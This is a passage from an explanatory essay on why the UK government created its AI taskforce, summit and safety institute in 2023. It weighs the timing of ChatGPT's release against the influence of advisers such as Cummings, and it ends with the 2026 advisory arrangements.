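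The advisers' concern does not seem to have been driving policy all along, because the visible changes all came after the public got access to ChatGPT in November 2022. AI became a new priority in March 2023, the taskforce followed in April, and the summit and the institute came in November. Some work may have gone on in private between September 2021 and ChatGPT's release, but it produced no institution and no announced budget, even though Phillips was there for most of that time, the strategy had given officials their tasks, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by the summer of 2022.

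Clifford explained the timing to MPs a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and he expected companies to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the models of 2024. Because nobody could predict what those models would be able to do, he said, Sunak had wanted to bring governments together before they arrived. Clifford's account started with the investment of the previous 18 months, from about May 2022, long after Cummings had left. A 2023 Guardian account likewise cited ChatGPT, warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and discussions among the G7 countries.

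Sunak's own statements also date from 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he told an audience at the Royal Society that the easy speech would have been about AI's opportunities. He then said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported. That is almost word for word the statement that the heads of the leading AI companies had signed in May, so he did not need to get the idea from a 2019 blog post.

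Cummings also had a chance to influence Sunak directly. The Sunday Times reported in December 2023 that he had met Sunak in December 2022 and again in July 2023 to discuss working for him. Cummings said he would have agreed only if Number 10 gave real priority to several subjects, including AI, and that Sunak turned him down. The first meeting was within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so he could have encouraged an interest that Sunak was forming anyway. But we have only Cummings's account of what he asked for, and he did not say the taskforce or the summit was his idea.

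ChatGPT and the warnings that followed explain why Britain responded in 2023, but the network may have affected how it responded. Sunak set up a small unit under an outsider with technical contacts and a direct line to the Prime Minister, the arrangement Cummings and Phillips had always preferred. Others supported it too. The government had used the same arrangement for the Vaccine Taskforce in 2020, which was widely praised, and the Blair-Hague report named that as the inspiration for the AI taskforce. Having people available who had thought about AGI for years probably saved Sunak some time, though nobody can say how much.

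In 2026 Number 10 gets its advice on AI from a taskforce whose chair, Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. The UK government set out these arrangements on 24 July in *AI to power change at the heart of government*.
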